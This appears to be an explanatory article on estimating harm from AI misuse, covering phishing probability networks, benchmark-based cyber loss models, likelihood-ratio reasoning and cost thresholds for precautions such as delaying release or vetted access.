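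The white paper's example is phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to steal a password or plant malware. Its network links factors such as the AI's command of language and the quality of email filters to the chance that an employee opens a malicious email. The paper doesn't calculate an overall risk, but a smaller version of the network shows how the calculation works. The click rates below come from a study the paper cites, and the other percentages are invented.

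| | Ordinary phishing | Phishing personalised by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of phishing emails | 70% | 30% |
| Gets past the filter | 10% | 20% |
| Recipient clicks, if the email arrives | 12% | 54% |
| Contribution to the overall click rate | 0.84% | 3.24% |

Adding the last row gives an overall click rate of about 4.1%. If a better filter stopped AI-personalised emails as often as ordinary ones, the rate would fall to about 2.5%. We can also use the network to infer the likely cause of a click. Given that someone clicked, the chance that AI had personalised the email is 3.24 / 4.08, or 79%, even though only 30% of the emails were AI-personalised.

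Larger networks need far more numbers. A node with ten yes-or-no factors pointing to it needs a probability for each of their 1,024 combinations. Basic networks also can't contain loops, so they can't easily represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other. A network can estimate the probability of harm, but Jackson and colleagues point out that society still has to decide how much harm is intolerable.

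### Turning benchmark scores into expected losses

The most ambitious attempt to connect benchmarks with harm is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). For each kind of attack, it estimates annual losses as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers built a separate model for each of nine scenarios. The attackers range from amateurs (OC1) to the most capable states on their most important operations (OC5).

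| Attackers | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing |
| OC2 | Data theft with bought passwords; stealing passwords to sell |
| OC3 | Flooding a website with traffic; ransomware against a small company; ransomware against a large company |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure site; sabotage of a large one |
| OC5 | Espionage |

They split each attack into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Benchmark scores then become probabilities as follows:

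1. Estimate from past attacks how often attackers without useful AI complete each step.
2. Choose the more relevant of two benchmarks, Cybench or BountyBench, and rank its tasks by difficulty.
3. Ask experts how often attackers would complete the step if they had a model that could solve every task up to a given difficulty.
4. Turn each expert's best guess and plausible range into a probability distribution.
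5. Draw a value for every factor at random, multiply them, and repeat many times to get a range of annual losses.

Experts estimate the other factors, such as the number of attackers, in the same way. Small improvements in each step can make the whole attack much more likely to succeed. If an attack needs five steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 33% of the time. If AI raises each step's success rate to 90%, the whole attack succeeds 59% of the time.

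The third stage is the weakest, because there are no data on how Cybench scores relate to the success of real attacks. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate this relationship, and nine accepted. Each made 50 estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against a small company, and revised them after a group discussion. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value for attackers without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

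For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds. On the scenario both groups covered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound, so the two groups' estimates of how much AI increased total losses could differ by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable model, which makes little sense when the stronger model can do everything the weaker one can.

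With the best AI of late 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios. Phishing had the largest relative increase. No single factor explained the increases across all scenarios, so a benchmark that measures only the chance of success would miss part of the effect.

The estimates fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. According to the simulated experts, AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But their ranges also tended to be narrower than those in the estimates without AI, and left out some of the rare, very large losses that raise an average. The estimates may therefore have fallen partly because the ranges were narrower.

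The researchers also estimated losses for a future model that could solve the hardest tasks they used from both benchmarks, and those losses were even higher. The best models have since solved nearly all of Cybench, so they already have some of the capabilities assumed for that future model.

### An estimate for Mythos Preview

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They estimated that annual harm would rise by $67.9 billion if anyone could use such a model through a public service.

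That figure depends on the researchers' assumptions about how many more attacks would happen and how often they would succeed. For example, they assume a 60% success rate for one class of attacker because Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones, even though that is a small number of attempts and there were no active defenders.

The researchers are more confident that public access would add over $1 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime, a reference point borrowed from California's AI law. They acknowledge that the law applies this figure to a single incident, not to a year's total. If cybercrime already costs $500 billion a year, any model that increased it by more than 0.2% would exceed $1 billion. Even with the lowest starting estimate, a 1% increase would be enough. The conclusion may well be right, but much weaker models would also meet the same test.

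Anterola and colleagues also tried the method on biology, but found the evidence too limited to set a threshold and gave no estimate of total harm.

### The problem of false precision

The main objection to these methods is that precise arithmetic can make guesses look like measurements. At a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), several of the 22 experts doubted that the available data justify complicated models. Adding detail to a model may give only "a false sense of accuracy".

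Multiplying uncertain factors makes the result more uncertain. Suppose each of the four factors in the formula for annual losses could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is uncertain by a factor of about nine either way. If all four factors are off by that much in the same direction, the total is wrong by a factor of 81.

Errors often go in the same direction, because a model that is good at one stage of an attack is usually good at others. Yet most current risk models treat their inputs as independent. Estimating how every pair of inputs is related would be a lot of work, since ten inputs form 45 pairs. Experts simulated by AI may also share the blind spots of the models they assess.

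Past events provide only a limited check on AI risk models. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models are meant to predict haven't happened. Even for ordinary cybercrime, records rarely show how much AI contributed.

Murray and colleagues reply that specific numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. It is easier to dispute and improve the claim that "AI will double the number of ransomware attackers" than the claim that "the risk is significant." Murray and colleagues don't recommend using their current figures for decisions, and they think comparisons between scenarios are more useful than the totals.

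This is a good reason to build the models, but it doesn't make their totals more accurate. As a compromise, the workshop report sensibly suggests building several models with different assumptions and seeing which conclusions they share. If two models' estimates of total losses differ by a factor of ten, but both models show that better email filters help more than better passwords, a defender can act on that shared result. A regulator who needs to know whether losses will exceed $1 billion still can't rely on either total.

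### Whose risk?

The answer also depends on how far the person using the model already is from causing harm, which CSIS pictures as a ladder. Evaluators should specify the actor, the harm and the obstacle that the model makes easier to overcome. They should also record what people still have to do themselves and whether the same skill helps defenders.

CSIS cites a study in which non-experts tried to write a laboratory protocol for producing a virus. Those with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with those who had only the internet. If 10% would have succeeded without the model, about 34% would have succeeded with it. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, by contrast, novices did no better at completing the core tasks with models than without them. Averaging these results for planning and physical work into a single "biology score" would hide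 where novices still get stuck, which is the most useful finding.

### A worked example

Some results do bear on the same question, and likelihood ratios are a simple way to combine them. Suppose the question is whether a model gives novices serious help with hacking, defined as at least doubling the share who can break into a small company's network. The likelihood ratio of a result is

probability of the result if the model gives serious help / probability of the result if it doesn't

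The evaluator multiplies the odds by the ratio. A result with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so it is no evidence either way. Odds of 1 to 1 correspond to a probability of 50%, and odds of 3 to 1 correspond to 75%.

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. The evaluator starts from even odds and then learns three things:

- **A high score on an exploit benchmark.** This would happen 90% of the time if the model gave serious help and 45% of the time if it didn't, so the ratio is 2.
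- **A verified case in which someone without security training obtained a working exploit.** The probabilities are 60% and 20%, so the ratio is 3.
- **A high yield of working exploits per dollar.** The probabilities are 80% and 40%, so the ratio is 2.

If the three results were independent, the odds would be 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 to 1, or 92%.

But the three results aren't independent. A model that is very good at writing exploits will tend to produce all of them, even if most novices can't use what it writes. Among models with high benchmark scores that don't give serious help, a verified case might turn up 40% of the time instead of 20%, so its ratio is then 60 / 40, or 1.5. Among models with both a high score and a verified case, perhaps 88% of those that give serious help and 80% of those that don't would also have a high yield, so its ratio is only 1.1.

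| Evidence so far | Probability if independent | Probability allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Benchmark score | 67% | 67% |
| Score and verified case | 86% | 75% |
| Score, case and yield | 92% | 77% |

Treating the evidence as independent makes the evaluator far too confident. It puts the chance that the model doesn't give serious help at 8%, when the chance is 23%. In the extreme case, five articles about the same exploit are a single piece of evidence. If each article has a likelihood ratio of 3, counting them separately would multiply the odds by 243 instead of 3.

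Now suppose that a controlled trial finds no significant benefit for novices. If the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting serious help, it would miss that help 64% of the time. A trial of a useless model would find no significant benefit about 95% of the time. The ratio is 0.64 / 0.95, or 0.67, so the probability falls only from 77% to 69%. The same finding from a larger trial should lower the evaluator's estimate much more. If that trial had an 80% chance of detecting serious help, the ratio would be 0.21 and the probability would fall to 41%.

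In the dispute over Mythos Preview, the near-tie on CyberGym has a ratio close to 1 because the benchmark is nearly saturated. The large gap on ExploitBench has a much higher ratio, so the evaluator should give ExploitBench more weight than CyberGym.

Choosing the ratios takes judgement, so this method can also produce false precision. Its advantage is that there are only a few numbers to argue about. A sceptic who thinks the verified case deserves a ratio of 1.1 instead of 1.5 can see the final probability drop from 77% to 71%, before any trial.

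### How sure is sure enough?

An evaluator doesn't need to be certain that a model is dangerous before acting. Let p be the probability that it is dangerous, C the cost of a precaution, and L the loss that the precaution would prevent if the model is dangerous. Taking the precaution costs C. Skipping it costs p × L on average. The precaution is therefore worth taking when

p > C / L

If a delay costs $20 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million, the evaluator should choose the delay if the probability of that loss is above 20%. The decision is the same whether the combined evidence puts the probability at 77% or 92%.

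L may be much less than the total loss, for example if a rival will soon release an equally capable model. If the delay would prevent only $25 million of the $100 million loss, the threshold rises from 20% to 80%.

Restrictions also take a tool away from defenders, and the harm they do has to include the attacks defenders would have stopped with it. CSIS warns against restricting models with hacking skills too heavily and wants defenders to be able to use them before attackers do. Anterola and colleagues assume that such models bring defenders no benefit, and call their estimate of $67.9 billion an upper bound. It would fall to $30.7 billion if defensive AI cancelled 75% of the added harm from common attacks such as phishing.

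Suppose the delay in the worked example also causes $50 million of losses that defenders with the model would have prevented. Vetted access could avoid most of those losses by giving trusted defenders the model, although some attackers might also obtain it.

| Precaution | Cost | Loss prevented | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay, ignoring defenders | $20 million | $100 million | 20% |
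| Delay, counting defenders' losses | $70 million | $100 million | 70% |
| Vetted access | $30 million | $90 million | 33% |

When defenders' losses are included, overlap between pieces of evidence can change the decision. After the small trial, the probability is 69%, just below the threshold for delaying the release. An evaluator who had treated the earlier evidence as independent would have put it at 89% and delayed the release. The threshold for vetted access is much lower, and even the 41% probability after the large trial would exceed it. When evaluators can't agree on the probability, a precaution that harms defenders less may be more useful than another test.

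The rule also helps explain why a developer's own interests may lead it to do too little. Suppose the developer pays the whole $20 million for a delay but would bear only $10 million of the $100 million loss. The delay would cost the developer twice what it saves, so it wouldn't act even if it were certain of the danger. For society, the threshold is still 20%. The rule also treats all losses as money that can be averaged, so people may reasonably want a lower threshold for harms that kill or can't be reversed.

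### Matching evidence to questions

Much of the conflict disappears once evaluators separate the questions that the evidence answers.

| Question | Best evidence | What would overturn the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model do it at all? | One verified success, with a record of the help it had | For a yes, proof that the model looked up the answer or that a person did the hard part. For a no, one success with a better scaffold or a larger budget |
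| Does it do it reliably? | Repeated attempts on each of many new targets, with realistic defences | A very different success rate on other targets or against active defenders |
| Is it cheap at scale? | Cost per confirmed success, including failed runs and human checking | Labour that the count left out, or a sharp change in prices |
| Is it better than existing tools? | A trial large enough to detect a useful difference, in which similar people work with and without the model | An older model or ordinary tool that does as well on the same budget, or a larger trial with a different result |
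| Does it cause harm in practice? | Attack records collected the same way over several years, with evidence of whether attackers used AI | Signs that reporting changed instead of crime, or that investigators missed many AI-assisted attacks |
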